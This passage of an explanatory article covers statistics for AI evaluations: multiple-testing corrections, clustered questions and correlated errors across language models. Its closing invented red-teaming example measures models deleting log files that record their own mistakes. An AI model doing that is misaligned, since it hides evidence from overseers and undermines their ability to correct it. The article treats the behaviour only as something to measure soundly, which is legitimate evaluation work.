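Kanduri and colleagues also compared several procedures on about 160 simulated datasets. Bonferroni and similar procedures produced few false positives but found the fewest real effects. Benjamini-Hochberg found the most real effects but often produced large clumps of false positives, and Benjamini-Yekutieli came in between. But about 60 of the datasets were included because Benjamini-Hochberg had performed very badly on them, so the comparison exaggerates how often it fails this way.

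An evaluator who wants to use the length of a list as evidence should test the length itself. Repeatedly shuffling the models' names on the transcripts shows how often chance gives a list as long as the real one.

### Combining the same evidence twice

The statistician R. A. Fisher devised a way to combine several p-values into one, which turns the idea of "too many coincidences" into a formal test. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the total by −2. If the m tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two p-values whose product is w, the combined p-value is

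w × (1 − ln w).

Two tests at p = 0.05 have w = 0.0025, so they combine to 0.0025 × 6.99, or 0.017, which is correct if the tests are independent. But if an evaluator scored the same transcripts with two copies of a judge that always agree, the second test would add no information, and the combined p-value should still be 0.05.

More copies make the error much worse. Fisher's method combines ten identical p-values of 0.05 into 0.000007, and with enough copies, any p-value below about 0.37 can give a combined p-value arbitrarily close to zero. If the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis whenever the combined p-value is at most 0.05, the chance of a false positive is 9% with two copies and 21% with ten. Real tests are seldom exact copies, but Hemerik warns that the method tends to produce too many false positives whenever p-values are positively dependent. For this reason, it would have been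 a mistake to use it on the twelve similarities between Pangu and Qwen.

Simes' test is safer. It rejects the joint null hypothesis if, for some k, the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most kα/m. Two identical p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of 0.05, as they should. Dependence can invalidate this test too, but Hemerik notes that examples are quite hard to find.

E-values can be combined by averaging, which is valid under any dependence. Grosso and colleagues explain that the average of several e-values is always an e-value for the hypothesis that all their null hypotheses are true, whereas multiplying them requires independence. For example, two copies of an e-value of 16.4 average to 16.4, but multiplying them would give 269.

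### The effective number of tests

If 20 correlated tests behave like a smaller number of independent ones, one could work out that number and use it in the Šidák correction. Geneticists developed formulas for this because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, which makes tests on them correlated.

The best-known formulas use the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the tests. For m tests, the eigenvalues add up to m, and each roughly measures how much of the tests' variation lies along one of m independent directions. Twenty independent tests have 20 eigenvalues of 1, while 20 identical tests have one eigenvalue of 20 and nineteen of 0. The red team's tests have one eigenvalue of 16.2 and nineteen of 0.2.

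Dale Nyholt proposed in 2004 that the effective number is

1 + (m − 1) × (1 − V/m),

where V is the variance of the eigenvalues. Here V is 12.8, and the effective number is 1 + 19 × 0.36, or 7.84. Li and Ji proposed a different rule in 2005. It adds up the fractional parts of the eigenvalues and then adds 1 for every eigenvalue that is at least 1. The large eigenvalue contributes 1.2 and the small ones 19 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the effective number is 5.

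To keep its chance of any false positive at 5%, the red team should correct for about 5.5 effective independent tests. Nyholt's formula is too strict, giving a chance of about 4%, and Li and Ji's is slightly too lenient. Li and Ji's estimate can also jump when the correlation changes slightly, and would be 6 if the correlation were 0.78 instead of 0.80.

No formula that uses only correlations can be exact, because the effective number of tests also depends on how extreme the result is. The next table shows, for each local p-value, how many independent tests would be as likely to produce it as the red team's 20 tests.

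| Local p-value | Chance that any of the 20 tests reaches it | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 4.1 |
| 0.0025 | 1.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.00001 | 0.011% | 11 |

Correlated tests often produce mild values together but rarely extreme ones, so the effective number of independent tests grows as the evidence becomes stronger. An evaluator who estimated this number from mild flukes and applied it to a very small p-value would correct too little. The trial factor for a particle search across a range of masses also grows with significance.

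### Shuffling all the tests at once

In 1993 Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published a method that needs neither an effective number of tests nor a formula for the correlations. It formalises the procedure of shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole search. Suppose the red team ran both models on the same 500 prompts and scored every transcript for the 20 behaviours.

1. For each behaviour, calculate a test statistic, such as the gap between the models divided by its standard error.
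2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' names. Use the same swaps for all 20 behaviours.
3. Recalculate the 20 test statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled maxima, then add the maximum from the real data.
5. Find the value that 95% of the 1,000 maxima don't exceed. Every behaviour whose real test statistic is above it is significant.
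6. Remove those behaviours and repeat the calculation with the rest, using the same shuffles. Stop when no new behaviour passes.

Using the same swaps for every behaviour preserves the correlations between the tests. If the 20 tests were copies of one another, the largest statistic would equal any single one, so the threshold would be that of a single test. If they were independent, the threshold would be close to Šidák's. The method therefore corrects for the effective number of independent tests.

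Hemerik demonstrates the gain with a dataset of five car models, testing whether fuel economy is correlated with each of ten other features. Five cars can be arranged in only 120 orders, so the smallest p-value was 1/60. Bonferroni multiplies this by ten to get 1/6, so it found nothing even at the lenient level of 10%. Westfall-Young found two correlations. In a larger dataset with 4,088 tests, it found 74 effects and Holm's method found 53. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the Westfall-Young threshold approaches the one an analyst would choose if they knew the true dependence between the tests.

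The method requires exchangeability, which means that when the null hypothesis is true, a dataset with swapped names must be just as likely as the real one. Equal averages don't guarantee this. Suppose an evaluator compares the lengths of 100 answers from one model with those of 1,000 answers from another, on unrelated prompts. The true averages are equal, but the first model's lengths have three times the standard deviation. Shuffling moves most of the first model's answers into the larger group, where each has less effect on the average. The shuffled data then typically have gaps between averages less than half as large as those that arise by chance in the real data. If the evaluator uses the raw gap as the test statistic, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 37% of the time. Dividing the gap by a standard error that allows for different spreads largely solves this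 in large samples.

Similarly, if the red team drew ten transcripts per prompt from each model, it should swap the model names on all ten together, because two models can be equally good overall and still differ on individual prompts.

When exchangeability is doubtful, an evaluator can use the Romano-Wolf method, which replaces the shuffles with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the scores for each prompt together, and measures how much the resampled gaps differ from the observed ones. This method doesn't assume exchangeability, but its guarantee is only approximate and depends on having enough prompts.

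### Simulated AI evaluations

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Ian Arawjo, who also retested the winter-break claim, tested these methods for evalstats, a software library for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, on 15 to 1,000 shared items. The table gives the results for pass-or-fail scores and for continuous scores, averaged over all these settings. "Winner found" means the best condition differed significantly from every other one.

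| Method | Any false positive, pass-or-fail | Winner found, pass-or-fail | Any false positive, continuous | Winner found, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

Shaffer's method is a version of Holm's that uses the logical relations between hypotheses instead of their correlations. If models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. So with three models, once one difference is significant, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true, and Shaffer's next threshold is α, while Holm's is α/2. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and after the first significant difference at most 36 null hypotheses can be true.

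The resampling methods came closer to the intended 5% but found the winner no more often than Shaffer's method did. This makes sense because comparisons between pairs of models are less correlated than the red team's 20 behaviours. If all the models have equally noisy, independent scores, two comparisons that share a model have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and comparisons with no model in common are uncorrelated. For 20 models and a large number of items, the exact threshold for all 190 pairs is 3.54 standard errors, while Bonferroni's is 3.65. Using Bonferroni requires only about 5% more data than using the exact threshold.

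Resampling also did badly on some small samples. On real benchmark results with only ten items, Romano-Wolf produced a false positive 7.8% of the time. In the simulations with pass-or-fail scores, Westfall-Young's rate reached 6.9% at 50 items. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, but Shaffer's method for fewer items or if any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, such as a model that failed only three items. The results in the table are close enough that Shaffer's method seems a reasonable default for comparing models even with more items. Resampling helps more when many measures come from the same transcripts.

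Two procedures performed well in the simulations, even though pairwise comparisons may violate their assumptions. Šidák-corrected confidence intervals contained all the true differences at least 95% of the time on average, for every type of score and every sample size. When there were no real differences, Benjamini-Hochberg produced at least one false positive in only 2.5% to 3.5% of simulations. That is also its false discovery rate in this case, because every result it reports is false.

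### The p-values have to be valid first

All corrections that start from p-values assume that each p-value is valid by itself. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, at or below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on. No adjustment for the number of tests or their correlation can repair p-values that fail this requirement.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can fail when p-values are valid only on average across the tests, with some too small and others too large. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) shows that the false discovery rate can then exceed its limit by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, even under positive dependence.

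AI judges are one source of invalid p-values. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring groups that did not differ, and ordinary tests at the 5% level found a difference 15% to 17% of the time. With real judges the rate was between 57% and 97%, although this was a deliberately harsh test in which a different judge scored each group. High agreement between the judge and human raters didn't prevent this. On five-point scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant. Using a random sample of human labels to estimate and remove the bias reduced the average rates to between 4% and 6%.

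Westfall-Young and Romano-Wolf are a partial exception, because they can work from the data without ready-made p-values. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) points out that the bootstrap version doesn't need the individual p-values to have the right distribution. This helps if the scores are skewed, for example, but not if the judge favours one model, since the favouritism is part of the data, or if the evaluator resamples transcripts that aren't independent.

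Treating related questions as independent can matter more than the choice of correction. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ignoring that questions came in groups made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Suppose the standard errors of all 1,350 gaps between equally good models were too small by a factor of 2.1. A gap that seemed to be 4.1 standard errors wide, just enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold, would really be less than two standard errors wide. About 5% of the gaps would pass by luck, giving roughly 67 false positives when the correction should usually allow none.

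## How far AI evaluation results are from independent

AI evaluation results depend on one another in several ways. Real benchmarks, like the simulated one in the last example, contain groups of related questions. Models usually answer the same questions, which makes them easier to compare if the analysis accounts for this. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a pattern found in several of them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

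### Questions and transcripts that share a source

Clustered data are observations that resemble one another because they share a source, such as questions about one passage or samples from one prompt. Suppose m observations come from one source, each has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If m observations from the same source were independent, their mean would have a variance of σ²/m. A correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. It adds ρ for each of the m − 1 other observations that an observation is correlated with. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives their effective number.

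Suppose a red team writes 20 scenarios and makes 25 variants of each, for 500 prompts. If the results for two variants of the same scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 500 prompts then give about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.8 times the one calculated by assuming independence. If the model never misbehaves in the test, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior at 0.6% with 500 prompts, but at 2% with 147. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same cluster size and correlation, but warns that using an effective sample size in such a rule is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, like the one Luettgau and colleagues used for GAIA, is more exact.

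Real correlations are often higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses carried as much information as about 407 independent ones.

AI evaluators mostly learned of the problem from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to evaluation statistics from Anthropic. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which can be calculated without knowing ρ. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average, then adds these products to the usual variance calculation. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two kinds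 of standard error on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error / usual one | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
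| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The type of source matters as much as the size of the groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school problem by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. For software-repair tasks from the same code repository, the correlation was only about 0.035, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

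Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole templates, they contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. With tasks from a single repository, the equivalent method failed every time because there was nothing to resample. Taking ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and using it to widen the usual interval brought coverage back to 93–98%. But a good fit to the design-effect formula doesn't prove that questions share a source. The formula also fitted MATH-500 well when each draw took whole blocks of questions with the same subject and difficulty, and the problem disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

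Repeated samples from one prompt are clustered too. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes the correlation between two answers to the same question one third. Even a thousand answers to each question are then worth no more than three independent ones. Repeated judgements are often worth even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. An evaluator can also create clusters by accident. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable correlation between a model's errors on different questions when each answer had its own random seed, but a clear correlation when all the questions in a run shared a seed.

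Red-teaming by a skilled person is an extreme case. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed.

### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged. The variance of the gap is

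Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard. If the two scores are equally variable and have a correlation of r across questions, the variance of the gap is 1 − r times what it would be with separate sets of questions.

Suppose model A answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 750. From the totals alone, the gap of 3 points has a standard error of 1.9 points, and p = 0.11. Suppose the individual answers also show that only A was right on 90 questions and only B was right on 60. The standard error then falls to 1.2 points, and p = 0.014. Both models were right or both were wrong on the other 850 questions, so those questions don't contribute to the gap, and a paired comparison no longer treats differences in their difficulty as noise.

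Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever possible. The paper's formula gives a reduction of a half when the correlation is 0.5, although one of its worked examples gives a third. Kotawala's typical saving, a factor of 2.15 in the number of questions, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, but the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 across pairs of models. The saving is also easy to miscalculate. An evaluator needs 1,028 questions to compare models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. Three of the five sample-size tools and formulas that Kotawala tried give 515 if the user multiplies their output by one minus the correlation.

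*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* extends the method to any number of models. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and noise. With two models, this is the same as the paired test. The F statistic compares the differences between models with the noise. For the six small models on 1,497 questions, including the question effect raised it from 2.90 (p = 0.013) to 4.45 (p = 0.0005). A first attempt, which included an effect for each subject but not for each question, produced almost none of this increase.

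The results of a paired comparison can still be clustered by subject, because one model may be better at law and the other at physics. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to detect reliably, up from four.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Correlation between models' results makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes their agreement less informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen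 the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated.

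Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. For two models from different companies, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy, about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

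Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Another possible reason is that accurate models miss fewer questions, and the ones they miss are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found examples of both. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and another question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

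So random wrong answers may be the wrong reference class. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter one for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it estimated from the other 36 how strongly each question attracts models to the same wrong answer. The remaining excess agreement was modest, averaging about 17% of the maximum possible for pairs whose writing was most alike by the paper's measure and 9% for pairs whose writing was least alike.

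The stricter baseline is better for judging whether two particular models have some special connection, because it removes whatever all models have in common. But that includes misconceptions that every model shares, which would make a second model's confirmation worthless, so the stricter baseline removes too much for judging whether that confirmation is independent.

Some shared causes of error are mundane. Ali looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on 500 questions. After allowing for overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. A weak excess remained, which depended largely on pairs of near-duplicate models.

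### Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3

The strangest pair that Kim and colleagues report is Google's text-unicorn@001 and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer. Both missed the same roughly 3,100 of Helm's 14,042 questions, or about 22%, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four. They agreed on an even larger share of all the questions, so each must have been about 78% accurate. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

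This pair stands out among 71 × 70 / 2 = 2,485 pairs, so the look-elsewhere effect applies. The table gives the rough probability, for three reference classes, that a single pair would differ on so few of its shared errors if the questions were independent.

| Reference class | Chance of agreeing on a shared error | Probability of so few differences |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answers | 33% | 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ |
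| The average Helm pair | 60% | 10⁻⁶⁷⁰ |
| Two related Llama models | 97% | 10⁻³⁴ |

Multiplying by 2,485 raises the last of these to about 10⁻³¹ and makes even less difference to the others. Clustering doesn't make chance a plausible explanation either. Even if the 3,100 questions were equivalent to only 31 independent ones, an average pair would agree on all 31 by chance about once in 7.5 million tries. Correcting for the 2,485 pairs raises that to about 1 in 3,000.

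Luck is therefore not a serious explanation, and the useful question is which shared cause produced the match. The candidates make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What else we should see |
|---|---|
| The two names led to the same underlying model, or nearly the same | Near-identical answers on other benchmarks |
| The test software sent or recorded one model's answers under both names | Ordinary levels of agreement when someone repeats the test |
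| One model learned from the other's answers | Strong agreement, but with more differences |
| Both models learned from similar text, or the answer key is wrong | Similar agreement with other accurate models |

Similar text and a faulty answer key are poor explanations for how closely text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 agree, because the other Helm models faced the same questions and the average pair agreed on only 60% of shared errors. It is also doubtful that one model learned from the other's answers, because the Llama pair in the table, a language model and a vision model apparently built on it, differed on shared errors more than 20 times as often as these two did.

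That leaves two possible explanations, a common underlying model or a mistake in the testing, and we can't tell which is right from the agreement figures alone. Neither would imply wrongdoing, since companies can license one another's models and test software can have bugs. The weight-based tests that researchers applied to Pangu require both models' weights. Without those, the best check would be to ask both models new questions through their developers' own services, if these versions are still available.

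### Why five models are not five replications

The design effect also applies to models. If M models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

As M grows, this effective number of models approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between models' errors | Effective number of 5 models | Of 15 models | Of any number, at most |
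|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Measured correlations are often near the bottom of the table. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 problems that called for rough numerical estimates. Errors by two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty would be worth about 1.1. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each problem had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

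The copies answered separately, but each problem pushed them all in the same direction. Letting them debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so a consensus after a debate is poor evidence that the answer is right. Combining different models of similar accuracy helped a little, but no combination beat the best single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify the cause of the shared error. Possible errors in the answer key affected 5.5% of the problems, too few to explain most of it. Their models were small to medium-sized, but Manrique and colleagues saw the same limit with larger ones. A majority vote of their 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

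A correlation between models' errors can reflect more than shared mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range from earlier research. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. So the 0.77 correlation shows that averaging these models gains little, but it overstates how similar their reasoning is.

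*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a related problem. From how often five models agreed, it estimates that their classifications were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. By this method, five perfect classifiers would count as only one, because they would always agree. To avoid this, an evaluator has to measure the correlation among items with the same true answer, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* did for its repeated ratings.

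Suppose a red team sees the same pattern in five models, at 1.5 standard errors in each (one-sided p = 0.067). If the five results were independent, the combined result would be 1.5 × √5, or 3.4 standard errors, with p = 0.0004. If the noise in the results has a correlation of 0.6 between each pair of models, the effective number of independent results is 1.47, and the combined result is 1.5 × √1.47, or 1.8 standard errors, with p = 0.034.

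Testing each model on different prompts would remove the part of this correlation that comes from shared prompts, but the models would still have a shared history. If all five learned an odd habit from the same web page, fresh prompts would confirm that each model has the habit, but the red team would still have found the influence of one page, not five independent examples of how language models develop. Supporting a claim about language models in general requires testing models that differ in the suspected cause, such as training data or developer.

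The effective number is also a poor guide to how often all the models will be wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two are uncorrelated, so the formula gives an effective number of three. If the number of models wrong on each question is always odd, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three are wrong on a quarter of questions. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

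Language models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few faulty questions could account for much of the excess. Still, anyone who checks an answer with several models should not use their average correlation to estimate the risk that all of them are wrong.

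### When similar models help

Similarity between models also has a benefit, because it lets a test set be reused more times before its results become unreliable. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues studied 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

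If two models answer almost identically, a lucky set of images raises both scores together, so testing the second adds little to the risk of a misleadingly high score. By the usual calculation, about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, chosen in advance, can be tested on 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. In another benchmark, 20 models from an automated search for better designs agreed on about 97.5% of images, and the gain was roughly tenfold.

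Correlated errors among models are probably part of the reason that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting on image benchmarks after years of reuse. The models could still have been improving, because two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. Language models' errors are also strongly correlated, which should reduce overfitting on their benchmarks too. An evaluator who uses this correlation to justify a smaller correction should also account for it when counting how many of those models confirm a finding.

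## One striking red-teaming result discounted step by step

This invented example applies the four views to a single result. A red team tests 12 models in 40 scenarios and collects 25 transcripts for each combination of model and scenario, or cell. That makes 480 cells and 12,000 transcripts. A judge grades every transcript for three bad behaviours, including deleting log files that record the model's own mistakes.

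This behaviour appears in 8% of all transcripts, so an average cell contains two cases. One cell contains nine, or 36% of its transcripts. The red team wants to report that this model is unusually prone to deleting logs in this scenario.

### Counting the search

If every transcript independently had an 8% chance of showing the behaviour, the probability of exactly k cases in a cell would be

C(25, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(25 − k),

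where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from 25. Adding this up from k = 9 to k = 25 gives a local p-value of 0.000084, or about 1 in 12,000.

The red team would have been just as interested in any other cell, so it applies the Bonferroni correction and multiplies the p-value by 480. This gives 0.040, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the judge graded three behaviours, and an unusual number of cases of either of the other two would also have made the report. The family therefore has 1,440 comparisons, and the corrected p-value is 0.12.

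That last step may be too strict, since the three grades come from the same transcripts and are probably correlated. The right figure is between 0.040 and 0.12, and shuffling the models' names on the transcripts would narrow the range. The next two steps matter far more, so the red team shouldn't spend long on this one.

### Choosing the reference class

The 8% is an average over 40 scenarios, and the rate varies between them. In this scenario, the other 11 models deleted logs in 55 of their 275 transcripts, or 20%. With 20% as the expected rate, the local p-value for nine or more cases is 0.047. Even if the red team had looked only at the 12 models in this scenario, there would be a 44% chance of at least one reaching nine cases.

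The two local p-values differ by a factor of more than 500 because they test different null hypotheses. The first assumes that every cell has the same 8% rate, which nobody believed. Suppose five of the 40 scenarios produce the behaviour in 20% of transcripts, whichever model is tested, and the other 35 produce it in about 6.3%. The overall rate is still 8% and no model is worse than any other. Yet we should expect nearly three cells with nine or more cases, and the chance of at least one is 94%. The corrected p-value of 0.040 is calculated correctly, but it only lets us reject the claim that every cell has the same rate.

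The red team's claim is about this model, so the other models in the same scenario are the better reference class. The 8% would be the right comparison for a claim about the scenario. That claim looks stronger, since 300 transcripts contained 64 cases and an 8% rate would give 24, but it may depend on how the red team happened to word the prompts.

### Twenty-five transcripts from five prompts

The calculations so far treat the 25 transcripts as independent, but the red team wrote five prompts for the scenario and drew five samples from each. If two samples from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 25 transcripts then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

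Nine cases in 25 correspond to about four in 11. At an expected rate of 8%, the probability of four or more in 11 is 0.0085, about a hundred times the original local p-value. A beta-binomial model, which needs no rounding, gives 0.008. Across 480 cells, we should expect about four results this extreme by chance, even if the 8% rate were right for every cell. At an expected rate of 20%, the probability is about 0.16, so the result isn't surprising even before accounting for the search.

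The red team can check the assumed correlation in two ways. It can estimate how alike samples from the same prompt are, and its 2,400 sets of five samples are plenty for this. It can also count the cells with nine or more cases. If this cell is the only one, the correlation may be lower than 0.3.

It should also look at how the nine cases are distributed across the five prompts. If one prompt produced five of them and another produced four, the model may be reacting to something specific in those two prompts. Two cases from each of four prompts and one from the fifth would be better evidence of a tendency across the scenario. Either way, five prompts are very few. The evalstats software, which Arawjo designed for small evaluations, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

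### Shrinking the estimate

The raw estimate of 36% is probably too high because the red team picked the cell for being extreme. To shrink it, the team can use a prior worth 20 transcripts, which means adding 20 imaginary transcripts with the average rate to the 25 real ones:

(9 + 20 × 0.08) / (25 + 20) = 10.6 / 45 ≈ 24%.

The weight of 20 comes from the spread of the cells' true rates, which have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. If the standard deviation were only three points, the prior would be worth about 81 transcripts and the estimate would fall to 15%.

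The estimate also depends on the reference class and on how many transcripts the red team really has. The table shows the estimate for different combinations of the two, always using a prior equivalent to 20 transcripts.

| Reference class | Real transcripts counted as | Local p-value | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and scenarios (8%) | 25 | 0.000084 | 24% |
| All models and scenarios (8%) | 11 | 0.0085 | 18% |
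| Other models, same scenario (20%) | 25 | 0.047 | 29% |
| Other models, same scenario (20%) | 11 | 0.16 | 26% |

Switching to the scenario's own rate makes the cell less surprising but raises the estimate. If log deletion is common in this scenario, a high count is weaker evidence that the model is unusual, but we should also expect the model to keep doing it there. A developer about to deploy the model for similar tasks should worry about the 26% even if other models are just as bad.

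### Designing the retest

The obvious retest is to write 50 new prompts for the scenario, collect one transcript from each and compare the rate with 8%. If the true rate is 8%, the chance of eight or more cases in 50 is 4.4%, so eight or more would be significant at the 5% level. Because the data are new, the result needs no correction for the original search.

| True rate for this model in this scenario | Chance that the retest is significant |
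|---|---|
| 8% | 4.4% |
| 18% | 70% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 24% | 94% |

This test has 94% power if the shrunk estimate of 24% is right, but a model that behaved exactly like the others in this scenario, with a rate of 20%, would also pass it 81% of the time. The red team would then announce that its finding had replicated when it had only confirmed that the scenario is difficult, because fresh data don't correct a badly chosen reference class.

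A better retest compares the models directly:

1. Write 300 new prompts for the scenario, and give each one to all 12 models once.
2. Calculate this model's rate of log deletion minus the average rate of the other 11, with a standard error based on the differences prompt by prompt.
3. Count the result as significant if the one-sided p-value is at most 0.05.
4. Before collecting any data, record the model versions, the definition of log deletion, the judge and the three steps above.

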